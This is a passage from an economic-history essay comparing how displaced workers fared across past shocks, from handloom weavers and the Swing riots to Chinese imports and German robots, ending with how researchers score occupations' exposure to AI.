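The historian Benjamin Elman argues that China's defeat by Japan in 1895 changed how people judged the earlier reforms. Before the war, many observers rated the Jiangnan Arsenal above its Japanese rivals. Afterwards, writers looked back at thirty years of reform and saw only failure. The Qing dynasty collapsed in 1912, but Chinese society survived and the effort to industrialise continued.

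Archaeologists and anthropologists made a broader version of this criticism in *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a collection edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee in response to Jared Diamond's popular book *Collapse*. The collection argues that such accounts often mistake the end of a government or way of life for the end of a people, and overlook how people adapted. Sharp made a similar mistake when he assumed that the Yir Yoront could not change their myths without losing them. Māori tribes suffered terrible losses, but they developed new tactics, forts and farming methods within about twenty years.

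The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, came closest to collapse. They had renounced war, and in 1835 two Māori tribes invaded the islands, killed many of them and enslaved the survivors. Disease killed many more. New Zealanders long believed that the Moriori had died out, but Moriori descendants are still alive.

The criticism goes too far if it treats survival as proof that all is well. When Taylor returned to Edward River in 1988, the old beliefs were still strong, but he also found widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglected children and fights that quite often ended in a killing. He did not try to explain these problems. They arose after fifty years of mission and state control and cannot simply be blamed on axes. Traditional rules offered no remedy for them. One younger man, a lay preacher, hoped the Church could train new leaders, though only a handful of people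 regularly attended its services.

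## Bargaining power, protest and public help

Unlike the Ottoman sultans and Qing officials, workers seldom had the power to delay a technology that threatened their trades. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers' power helps explain why machines left so many British workers poorer in the early nineteenth century and why later generations did better.

In their account, workers share in the gains from machines only under two conditions. Employers must still need people, either for new tasks or because cheaper goods bring in enough extra sales. Workers must also be able to claim part of the gains, usually through unions or votes. A standard bargaining model shows how the two conditions interact:

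weekly pay = outside option + bargaining share × (value the worker adds − outside option)

Suppose a worker adds 100 pence a week to an employer's income and could earn 60 pence elsewhere. A worker with enough bargaining power to claim half the difference earns 80 pence, and one with no bargaining power earns 60. If a machine raises the value each worker adds to 140 pence, the first worker's pay rises to 100 pence and the second's stays at 60. If the machine instead does most of the work, so that each worker adds only 70 pence, the first worker earns 65.

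Many economists would object that employers who need workers compete for them. If a rival mill offers 90 pence, a worker without a union can leave, and pay rises without bargaining. The strength of this objection depends on how easily people could change employers. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit each other's mills.

### Why Ricardo changed his mind

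Ricardo wrote little about power in the workplace. His famous change of mind concerned the first condition, whether employers would still need people. The 1817 edition of his *Principles* mentioned no harm from machinery. That May he rejected an argument in a letter from John Barton, who had written a pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes. Ricardo replied that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". In 1821 he added a chapter in which he concluded that machinery could "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

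Ricardo's example is a capitalist who starts each year with £13,000 of food and other necessities, which he pays out as wages. His workers produce £15,000 of the same goods. He consumes £2,000 as profit and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods. After he takes his usual £2,000, only £5,500 is left for wages, so at the old wage rate he can employ 42 per cent as many people. His profit has not changed, so he has no reason to avoid the machine. Ricardo thought that higher output could later lead to more saving and more hiring.

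Nobody is sure what persuaded Ricardo. Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed his mind, since he had already considered and rejected Barton's argument. He entered Parliament in 1819, when the weavers' protests were at their height, served on the committee on poor relief, and in his first speech named inadequate wages as one of two great evils. But the reasoning in his new chapter closely resembles Barton's, as Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter both noticed, and its example involves no weavers or power looms. In December 1819, after months of unrest in the cotton districts, Ricardo was still telling the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. The weavers' distress may have led him to reconsider Barton's argument, but he left no known statement that it did.

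He did not want governments to hold machines back. If they did, he argued in the same chapter, owners would take their capital abroad, which would hurt workers more than the machines would.

### What the weavers asked for

The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament to set a minimum rate for their work. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own. From 1799 to 1824 the Combination Acts also made it a crime for workers to join together to raise their pay. The Acts covered employers' agreements too, but the government did not enforce them against employers.

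The Commons refused a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. In 1811 a committee answered more petitions by declaring that Parliament should not interfere with people's freedom to sell their labour on any terms they chose. By 1818 many weavers had concluded that Parliament itself had to change. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered on St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand wider voting rights. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18 people and injuring hundreds, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* People called the attack Peterloo, after the battle of Waterloo four years earlier. The government responded by restricting public meetings. A parliamentary committee of 1835 was more sympathetic to the weavers, but Parliament never passed the wage law that their supporters proposed.

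### Whether a wage law could have saved them

In Allen's accounts of the cloth trade, the premium that weavers earned over a labourer's pay between 1800 and 1814 raised the price of cloth by about 12 per cent. If customers were as sensitive to price as Bessen estimates Americans were in 1810, this suggests that a legal minimum rate preserving the premium would have cut sales by about a fifth, and roughly one weaver in five would have lost the work so that the others could keep their pay.

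The law would also have encouraged mill owners to buy power looms, since even slow looms were worth buying while weavers earned more than labourers. By the early 1820s looms were fast enough to undercut hand weavers even at a labourer's wage. A minimum wage might have helped before then, when overcrowding in the trade was hurting weavers more than machines were. But magistrates would have had to enforce it among some 200,000 people who worked at home, many of them ready to accept less rather than have no work.

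The royal commission that reported on the handloom weavers in 1841 rejected wage regulation for similar reasons. It advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Joel Mokyr, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, stresses conditions that no wage law could have changed, including bad harvests, wartime grain prices and an unprecedented rise in population.

Wages in general also began to rise before workers had much political power. Even the gloomier estimates show real wages growing steadily from the late 1830s. Most working men got the vote only in 1867 or 1884, and unions had no secure legal status until the 1870s. Morgan Kelly and colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, found that farm wages in the north of England rose relative to those in the south between 1770 and 1860. Both regions had the same Parliament and union laws. The difference probably arose because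 northern mills and mines competed with farmers for workers.

The mule spinners are better evidence that bargaining power matters. Their unions helped men keep a well-paid job after mill owners could buy machines that needed less strength and skill, partly by excluding women. Mule spinners worked together in factories and could stop production by walking out, whereas weavers were scattered across the countryside, and a merchant who lost one could easily find another.

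On this evidence, unions and votes probably could not have saved handloom weaving. They might have slowed the fall in pay before 1820, and they could have secured public help for weavers too old to leave the trade. They also affected conditions in the mills. In 1833, a year after Parliament gave Manchester and other industrial towns their own MPs, it passed a Factory Act that sent inspectors to enforce limits on child labour.

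### Luddites and Swing rioters

Some workers who got nothing from Parliament attacked machines. The Luddites, named after the mythical leader Ned Ludd, were most active in the Midlands and northern England between 1811 and 1813. In Nottinghamshire, stocking knitters mostly smashed types of frame that their trade had used for generations. They picked out employers who had cut pay rates or sold shoddy stockings, so the attacks were a form of bargaining by people who could not legally strike. Some employers raised their rates for a time. In Yorkshire, croppers, who were skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked new frames that did the same job, but machines still replaced them. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

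Threshing machines provoked a larger uprising. Farm workers had threshed by hand, using a flail to separate grain from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and over the next two years there were about 3,000 incidents of arson, machine breaking and other unrest across 45 counties. Many threatening letters carried the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

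Bad harvests, shrinking poor relief and news of revolution in France may all have contributed to the riots. To isolate the effect of threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, identified parishes that had them from farm sales and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

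Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Newspaper advertisements also missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption, much as Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to other countries. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, which grew badly on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as those with none. The two groups had been equally prone to unrest before 1830, but afterwards the heavy-soil parishes had far fewer riots.

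By this method each recorded machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in a simple comparison of parishes. The larger estimate must be too high, because the researchers recorded about 600 machines, which implies some 3,800 riots, more than actually occurred. Many machines went unrecorded, so each recorded one stands for several others. This explains why the effect per recorded machine is so large, but not why the implied total exceeds the real number of riots. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, and farms on wheat land may have differed in other ways that made labourers angrier. Even at the low end of the margin, machines would account for about 1,900 riots, compared with little more than 200 in the simple comparison. Machines clearly added to the unrest, but their share of it is uncertain.

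Labourers with other options rioted less. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they are consistent with the case of the weavers, who protested most when they had no other options.

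The courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out, and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. The rioters did achieve something. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that riot areas adopted new technology more slowly, and produced fewer patents, for decades afterwards. Labourers there presumably kept some winter threshing work for longer, while farms were less productive. Research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck also links the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote to more men but not to farm labourers. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

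### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Governments can also let a shock happen and help the people it hurts. The United States tried this with imports in 1962, when President Kennedy persuaded Congress to cut tariffs and create Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and free training to workers who lost their jobs as a result. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that workers filed 26 applications in the first six years and officials approved none of them. Unions came to call the programme "burial insurance".

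In 1974 Congress loosened the rules for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps workers who lose their jobs to imports, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81 per cent to below 15 per cent. During the surge in Chinese imports, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Economists estimate that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs.

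The best evidence on the workers the programme reached comes from Hyman (2018), *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Workers applied in groups, and the Department of Labor assigned each application to an investigator, who decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoffs. Some approved far more applications than others, so two groups laid off from the same industry could have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their skills or prospects. Hyman used these differences to estimate the programme's effect on about 300,000 workers over 20 years.

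Workers who got help lost about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who got no help. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In regions with high unemployment, workers who got help were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Few workers in towns exposed to Chinese imports made these changes.

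The programme made up for some of the lost income, but by the tenth year the workers who received help were earning no more than those who did not. The gain faded only in states where training courses were short, so Hyman thinks the skills people learned there went out of date.

Whether the programme was worth the money depends on whether income support counts as a cost. Two years of training cost about $20,000 and income support about $30,000, and together they equal the gain in earnings. But the income support is a transfer from taxpayers to workers, not a loss to society as a whole. Hyman estimates a return of between zero and 9.1 per cent a year and considers this range conservative, partly because not everyone in an approved group used the benefits.

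The official evaluation found much worse results. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, by Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), compared participants with similar people who claimed only unemployment benefits, and estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites this result and three earlier evaluations in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* as grounds for ending the programme. But the 2012 study followed people for only four years, and many spent two or more of those in training and then looked for work in the Great Recession. People who sign up for long training may also have worse prospects to begin with, a problem that Hyman's use of investigators avoids. His estimate is more convincing, though it applies to applications on which investigators might disagree.

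A cheaper part of the programme paid workers over 50 up to $10,000 towards their lost wages if they took a lower-paid job. Hyman and two co-authors compared people laid off just before and just after turning 50. The offer raised the older group's chance of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent over the first two years, and their earnings over four years by $18,000. The extra tax they paid more than covered the cost. These workers were much older than those who usually gain from training, and the payment rewarded them for taking a new job quickly instead of spending years on a course.

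Public help may also reduce political protest. Yotam Margalit found that voters in 2004 turned more strongly against the governing party in places that had lost jobs to imports, and that the effect was larger where officials had refused a higher share of applications for help. The study compares places, so its results may partly reflect other differences between them.

Congress let the programme lapse in July 2022. By March 2025, 1,147 applications covering 192,296 workers were waiting for decisions officials no longer had authority to make, according to the Department of Labor's *Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Congress had provided $466 million for 2023. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million, mostly to keep offices ready for workers who qualified before the lapse. A bill introduced in March 2026 to revive and expand the programme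 has not advanced, according to congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

### Training, unemployment pay and the European comparison

Other American training programmes show gains. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help with job hunting. Among those from occupations with high exposure to AI, such as customer service and office work, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moving into less exposed work. The people who chose training may have been more determined, so the true effect could be smaller. The gain also depends on less exposed occupations having room for newcomers.

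Unemployment insurance reaches more people, but it is meant to cover living costs during a job search, not a permanent pay cut. American benefits normally last up to 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If benefits replace half of a worker's pay, 26 weeks of them are worth a quarter of a year's earnings. A worker whose pay is 25 per cent lower for six years, as in Pennsylvania, loses a year and a half's earnings.

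Countries differ widely in how much displaced workers lose. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to employment records from seven European countries. It matched each worker who lost a job in a mass layoff with a similar worker who did not. The displaced workers were aged 50 or under and had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people.

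Five years after workers lost their jobs, their earnings were about 10 per cent lower in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 per cent lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Losses in France were close to those in Scandinavia, and Austria's were in between. Most of the gap came from people who never returned to work. In the three southern countries, displaced workers were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be without a job after five years, compared with about 5 points in Scandinavia and France. Among those who did find work, the loss in daily pay ranged from 4 per cent in Denmark to 17 per cent in Spain.

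These figures are not comparable with the American ones, because Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers in Pennsylvania with people who stayed at the same firm throughout. When Bertheau and colleagues applied a similar rule to their own comparison group, the estimated losses could double.

In an earlier version of their European study, Bertheau and colleagues reported that a country's use of active labour market policies, such as job-search help, training and subsidised jobs, predicted a significant part of the differences between countries in displaced workers' losses. Denmark and Sweden have long spent heavily on these policies. But seven countries are too few to separate the effect of the policies from that of other national differences. The Spanish data begin in 2007, so they mostly cover a severe slump and its aftermath, when no amount of job-search help could have found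 work for everyone. Portugal long had some of the strictest rules against dismissal in the rich world, yet its displaced workers lost three times as much as Denmark's. Making layoffs difficult protects people who have jobs, but it can also make employers reluctant to hire people who have lost theirs.

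## Transitions that went better, and the conditions that separate them from the failures

Germany also protects workers against dismissal. By 2014 its factories had many more industrial robots per worker than American ones, yet the robots did little harm to most people already working there. Some other large shocks also did less lasting damage than one might expect. Japan lost few jobs to Chinese imports, most American farm families found better-paid work in towns, and Pittsburgh recovered from losing its steel mills, though Youngstown did not. Comparing these cases with the failures helps to show which features of the failures did the damage.

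### German factories and robots

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that does work such as welding, painting or assembly without an operator. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. They had robot counts by industry but not by county, so they predicted each county's total from its mix of industries, much as Autor and colleagues measured exposure to imports. They estimated that each additional robot removed about 1.7 factory jobs and added about 2 jobs elsewhere in the county, mainly in firms that sell services such as IT, cleaning or security to other businesses. These estimates are imprecise, but the net effect on employment was close to zero. Using the same method, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced total employment in the United States.

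Slightly more than half of the lost factory jobs would have gone to young people starting work. Many of them found work in services instead, and more of them went to university. Robots made people who already had factory jobs in 1994 more likely to be at the same plant twenty years later. Three quarters of the additional workers who stayed had changed occupation, typically to one that paid better and involved less routine work.

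The economists also followed 720,562 factory workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared people from industries that installed about 26 robots per 1,000 workers with people from industries that installed between 5 and 6. Over twenty years the more exposed group spent 171 more days at their original plants, and their total earnings differed by less than a tenth of one year's pay. Machine operators did worse, losing 41 per cent of a year's pay, or about 2 per cent of their earnings each year. People who had to leave their plant usually took a lasting pay cut.

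German labour institutions may explain part of this. Employees elect works councils, which have a say in how a firm reorganises and can agree to depart from union pay deals to prevent mass layoffs. In the more unionised half of the country, robots did twice as much to keep workers at their old plants and eliminated only a third as many factory jobs. But the margins of error are so wide that both differences could be due to chance, and the unionised regions may differ in other ways.

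The shock was also small. The average county gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers over the two decades. At 1.7 jobs lost per robot, that is about 8 jobs per 1,000 workers, or roughly 3 per cent of factory jobs. If careers last forty years, half of factory workers would have retired in that time anyway, so most employers could cut jobs by hiring fewer young people. By comparison, American regions with well above average exposure to Chinese imports lost an extra one in seven of their factory jobs.

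A study by Alexander Bertermann and co-authors, which 190researchblog summarises in *Training or Retiring?*, found that robots raised early retirement among German factory workers. Robots also led to more training, but in local services rather than in the factories. The public pension system therefore paid part of the cost of adjusting.

### Germany and Japan under Chinese import competition

Germany's imports from China grew from almost nothing in the late 1980s to more than €50 billion in 2008. Its exports to China also grew, to about €30 billion, because China needed machinery and its richer customers wanted German cars. *The Rise of the East and the Far East* (Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum, 2013) found that imports from China had little effect on German jobs. Germany already bought many of its textiles and similar goods abroad in the 1980s, so Chinese producers mainly took sales from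 producers in countries such as Italy and Greece.

Trade with Eastern Europe was a bigger shock for Germany. After the Iron Curtain fell, factories there began to export car parts and other goods that Germans still made. German regions that specialised in these goods lost jobs, but regions with strong export industries gained more jobs than the others lost. The economists estimate that trade with China and Eastern Europe left Germany with 442,000 more jobs in 2008 than it would otherwise have had, almost all of them because of Eastern Europe.

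A national gain did not protect every worker. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum's *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany* (2021) followed 2.4 million factory workers for ten years each. Import competition lowered the average worker's earnings only slightly, but low-skilled workers lost more, especially if their experience was useful only in their own industry. People who lost their jobs in mass layoffs recovered more slowly if imports had hit their industry. Workers in export industries gained, and about half of that gain came from staying with their employer and half from moving to another firm in the same industry. Few American furniture workers had a growing firm in their industry to move to.

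Germany may now be losing this advantage. Michigan Public (2025) reports that economists are warning of a "second China shock" that threatens the industries the first one spared. *China Shock 2.0* (2026), from the European think tank CER, traces much of the country's economic weakness to lost export demand. Ostertag's *Fact of the Week* (2026) notes that exports to China have fallen by more than 40 per cent as a share of German output since 2021, and that Germany has lost more than 400,000 jobs linked to them. The German car industry lost 42,300 jobs in a year, according to Clean Energy Wire. Germany still has its unions and works councils, so the next few years should show how much of its earlier success was due to them and how much to foreign customers.

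*A Tale of Two Countries* (Choi, Endoh and Sasahara, 2024) calculates that Chinese imports added 70,000 factory jobs in Japan in the 1990s and 2000s. By the same method, it calculates that they eliminated 1.82 million in the United States. Finished goods from China reduced factory jobs in both countries, but Japan gained jobs overall because its manufacturers used Chinese parts and materials to make their own products more cheaply and sell more of them. Nintendo, for example, had about 70 per cent of its Game Boy Advance consoles made in China while it kept other tasks in Japan.

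Regional studies of Japan mostly find that imports from China brought some benefits. Taniguchi (2019) found that they raised factory employment in Japanese prefectures between 1995 and 2007, and attributed this to imported parts and materials. Kainuma and Saito (2020) found that imports harmed the factories that competed with them directly, but that supply chains brought offsetting gains. Haneda and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Imports from China on Employment*, found less favourable results for 2002 to 2014. Imported parts raised employment in the same year but slowed its growth in the next, and imported machinery and equipment may have reduced employment, especially among women.

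The United States also had more jobs to lose. In *The China Syndrome*, Kiyota, Maruyama and Taniguchi (2021) used the same method to estimate how trade with China affected jobs in six countries from 2000 to 2014. It reduced employment in the United States and Britain, had roughly no net effect in Japan and France, and increased employment in Germany and South Korea. They put the American loss at 1.53 million jobs, but at only 257,000 when they left out textiles, clothing and leather. That industry still employed over 1.2 million Americans in 2000 and lost nearly half of those jobs by 2007. The data cover only 19 broad industries per country, so the totals are rough.

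Japanese factory employment still fell from about 15.5 million at its peak to 11 million in 2012, almost as large a fall in proportion as the American one, from 18 million to 12 million. The Japanese studies are good evidence that Japan avoided most of the damage from one competitor, but they count jobs and do not follow individual workers, so they do not show how people who lost factory jobs for other reasons coped.

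### Americans leaving the farm

In 1900 about two in five American workers, nearly 12 million people, worked on farms. By 1950 about 7 million did, and by 1970 about 3.5 million, or fewer than one worker in twenty.

Most farmers did not have to change occupation in middle age. Retirement alone can shrink an occupation by about 2.5 per cent a year if no young people join it. Farm employment fell by only about 1 per cent a year between 1900 and 1950, so the whole decline could have come from many farm children choosing other work. Many adults left too, particularly during the world wars, when factories paid well. Low crop prices still cost many families their land in the 1920s and 1930s.

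Adão and colleagues found that the growing factories required little specialised skill, so older men could take jobs there too. Children also had more schooling. *The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) describes how a "high school movement" began around 1910 and helped to narrow the pay gap between more and less educated workers until 1980. In a separate study that includes the prairie farm states, Goldin and Katz estimate that 6 per cent of American 17-year-olds finished high school in 1900. By 1940 the typical 18-year-old had finished. According to *The Legacy of U.S. Educational Leadership*, American high schools offered "training for life", whereas European ones mainly prepared pupils for university. The American schooling probably made it easier for farm children to get office and skilled jobs, although national wage gaps are only indirect evidence of that.

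The transition was much harsher in the cotton South. Sharecroppers, many of them Black, farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop. They had no land to sell, and many Southern counties had no public high school for Black children. In 1933 the federal government began to pay cotton growers to plant less, to raise prices. Fligstein (2020) argues in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* that large landowners responded by cutting their cotton acreage, buying tractors and displacing their tenants. In this account, federal policy set off the migration more than the tractor did.

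*Labor for the Picking* (Whatley, 2009) explains why landowners had an incentive to replace tenants with wage labourers. The programme made the right to farm land more valuable but gave tenants no secure claim to a share of that value. Landowners had kept tenants all year partly to be sure of enough pickers at harvest, but in the Depression they could easily hire pickers for the harvest alone.

Historians disagree about whether the mechanical cotton picker then drove out the workers who remained. Machines picked less than a tenth of the American crop around 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that workers in the Mississippi Delta region had already left for better opportunities, and that the machine let planters carry on without them. The dates support Holley for the 1940s, when the South's rural Black population fell by 21 per cent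 while the machines were still rare (Living History Farm, *Cotton Harvesting*).

In the following years, by contrast, workers seem to have left largely because demand for farm labour fell. *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, Grove and Heinicke's study of 12 cotton states from 1949 to 1964, found that this mattered more than higher wages elsewhere, and attributed the fall to machines, government farm programmes and lower cotton prices. Many who left before 1950 probably chose to go, while many who left later probably had little choice. By 1970 the South's rural labour force had largely gone, as Heinicke and Grove describe in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*.

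Migrants to northern cities generally earned much more than they had in the cotton fields. But many settled in cities such as Detroit and Youngstown, which began to lose factory jobs within the migrants' working lives.

### Pittsburgh beside Youngstown

Pittsburgh is about 60 miles from Youngstown and lost most of its steel jobs in the same years. Pittsburgh's population fell from 677,000 in 1950 to 303,000 in 2020, and Youngstown's fell from 168,000 to 60,000. The cities differed in what replaced the mills. The Pittsburgh area had more than two million people, two research universities, large hospitals and several corporate headquarters, while Youngstown had a smaller university and far fewer big employers outside steel and cars. In 1984 the US Defense Department set up a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon, one of Pittsburgh's two research universities. The hospital group UPMC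 is now one of the Pittsburgh region's largest employers, and incomes in the area are close to the national average.

The steelworkers gained little from this. Displaced workers in the Pittsburgh region lost even more pay than those around Philadelphia, and most of the new jobs in research and medicine required qualifications the steelworkers did not have. Pittsburgh recovered, but the experience of its displaced workers belongs with the failures. Comparing two cities also cannot show whether size, universities or federal research money mattered most, because Pittsburgh had more of all three.

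### The cases against six conditions

The table compares these cases with the failures. Where figures exist, the speed column gives the average yearly fall in jobs, for comparison with the 2.5 per cent that retirement can absorb. American factories, for example, had 17.3 million jobs in 2000 and 11.5 million in 2010, a fall of 4 per cent a year. The table leaves out the Yir Yoront, the Māori and the Ottoman and Qing empires, where the damage was mainly to social order or state power. "Unknown" means the studies discussed here do not give a clear answer.

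| Case and outcome for incumbents | Speed | Skill transferability | Geographic concentration | Outside options | Savings and ability to move | Bargaining power or public help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers: failed | 9% a year, 1833–50 | Poor | High | Few, mostly for the young | Little saved | Weak |
| Hand spinners: failed | A few decades | Unknown | Low | Few for women | Families could seldom move together | Weak, some parish relief |
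| Older telephone operators: many failed | Overnight in each town | Good | Low | Some, often lower paid | Savings unknown, some moved | Unknown |
| US factory workers facing Chinese imports: many failed | 4% a year, 2000–10 | Poor without a degree | High | Mostly lower paid | Few moved | Weak, help reached few |
| Youngstown and British coalfields: failed | Most jobs gone in 4 to 15 years | Poor | High | Few nearby | Low house prices discouraged moving | Strong unions, limited aid |
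| Pittsburgh steelworkers: failed, though the city recovered | A few years | Poor | High | Few in the 1980s | Unknown | Strong unions, limited aid |
| Southern sharecroppers: mixed | About 30 years | Enough for unskilled factory work | High | Good in the 1940s, worse later | No savings, but many moved | Weak, subsidies favoured landowners |
| Other US farm families: better | 1% a year, 1900–50 | Good, especially for the young | High | Many | Varied, some owned land | Public high schools |
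| German factory workers and robots: better | 1% a year, 1994–2014 | Good within the plant | High in car towns | Good within the plant, poor for leavers | Unknown | Strong |
| German factory workers and Eastern trade: better on average | Two decades | Good in export industries | High | Many in export industries | Savings unknown, few moved | Strong |
| Japanese factory workers: unknown, few jobs lost to China | Under 2% a year | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

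The clearest difference between the better transitions and the failures is whether workers had good alternatives to their old jobs. In the better cases most had decent ones, sometimes at the same firm, while in every failure they had few. This argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence that hand weavers lacked alternatives is that they stayed while their pay collapsed. Counts of vacancies or jobs are better evidence because they don't depend on what the displaced workers did. In 1820, for example, British mills had far too few weaving jobs for the country's hand weavers.

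The speed of job loss also separates the cases fairly well. Where a yearly figure exists, jobs fell by more than 2.5 per cent a year in the failures and more slowly in the better transitions. These figures are national averages, though, and a trade can shrink slowly across a country while one town loses all its jobs in that trade overnight, as happened with telephone operators. Speed is also linked to whether workers have other jobs to go to, because a slow decline gives other industries time to grow.

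Most of the groups in the table, whether they did well or badly, lived in places that depended heavily on their industry. The hand spinners lived all over Britain and still lost their work. Geographic concentration probably makes a loss worse by hurting shops, house prices and public services, but it cannot explain why some groups did badly and others did well.

The evidence on bargaining power is similarly mixed. American steelworkers and British miners had some of the strongest unions of their time, while farm families had none. Unions can win workers different jobs in a plant that still needs people, as German unions may have done, but they can do much less when the plant closes. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view that workers need both bargaining power and employers who still want their labour.

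In many of the failures, workers' skills didn't transfer well to other jobs, but the operators had useful office skills and many of the older ones still lost out. Workers' savings are mostly unknown. Sharecroppers left the South with almost nothing, while German workers, who rarely move between regions, did fairly well where they were. Being able to move seems to matter less when there are good jobs nearby.

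We cannot tell from these cases how much each condition matters on its own. Rating six conditions as either good or bad gives 64 possible combinations, and the table has only eleven rows, some of which cover the same country or industry. German workers exposed to robots had a slow shock, a growing employer and strong unions, so their experience fits several explanations equally well. The telephone operators come closest to a test of speed alone, since their jobs disappeared overnight in towns that often had other work for women. The young women who came after them found jobs, but the older operators still suffered, so good local jobs evidently do not make up for everything an established worker loses.

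### Checking the pattern against studies of individual workers

Studies of thousands of displaced workers find smaller earnings losses in dense areas and strong local economies, which supports the idea that it matters whether workers have other jobs to move to. But the studies suggest that this explains only part of the loss. Jacobson and colleagues' estimates for Pennsylvania imply that a stronger local economy would have spared workers less than a third of their long-term losses.

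The same research finds that transferable skills help modestly and that savings have little effect on later pay, which fits the mixed results in the table. Public help has a larger role in this research than in the cases. Displaced workers lost far less in Scandinavia than in southern Europe, though policy may not be the only reason.

The six conditions leave out age, one of the strongest predictors in the worker studies. Age also helps explain the better transitions. On American farms before 1950 and in German factories, much of the adjustment came from young people who never entered the shrinking work, so fewer experienced workers had to start again. People in Germany who did lose established jobs often fared badly too. Workers who left plants with robots lost pay, and Dauth and colleagues found lasting damage after mass layoffs in industries that faced import competition.

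This suggests that speed matters mainly because it determines how many people lose a job in mid-career. The worker studies cannot test this directly because they begin with people who have already lost their jobs.

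## Which workers and places AI exposes, compared with earlier shocks

Most people hurt in the earlier failures had little schooling, and many lived in towns that depended on one industry. What AI can do overlaps most with office work, which graduates often do for good pay in large cities. Some economists therefore expect it to do less lasting damage than Chinese imports did. Others think it could do to San Jose or Boston what the steel closures did to Youngstown. AI has not yet caused job losses on that scale, so both sides rely on estimates of which jobs it could affect.

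### How researchers score exposure to AI

Many American estimates start from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They asked whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time for each task in an occupation by at least half. Human reviewers and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model both rated the tasks, and their ratings mostly agreed.

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. In the version Manning and Aguirre use, a task counts in full if the language model is enough by itself, and as half a task if it would also need specialised software. If three of an occupation's ten tasks need only the model and four also need specialised software, its exposure is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 50 per cent.

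These ratings have predicted the use of AI fairly well. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of about 0.67 between an occupation's exposure and how much its workers use AI. Predicting job losses is much harder, because exposed occupations can change in opposite ways. David Autor, who led much of the research on Chinese imports, gave two examples in his interview with Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*. Ride-hailing apps removed the need for taxi drivers to know a city's streets, so many more people could do the job and existing drivers faced new competition. Computers took over much of the bookkeeping in accountancy, but accountants moved on to planning and forecasting, which takes more skill. An exposure score would not have separated the two cases. Autor and Thompson (2026) conclude in *Beyond Job Displacement* that it is very difficult to know which occupations will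 thrive.

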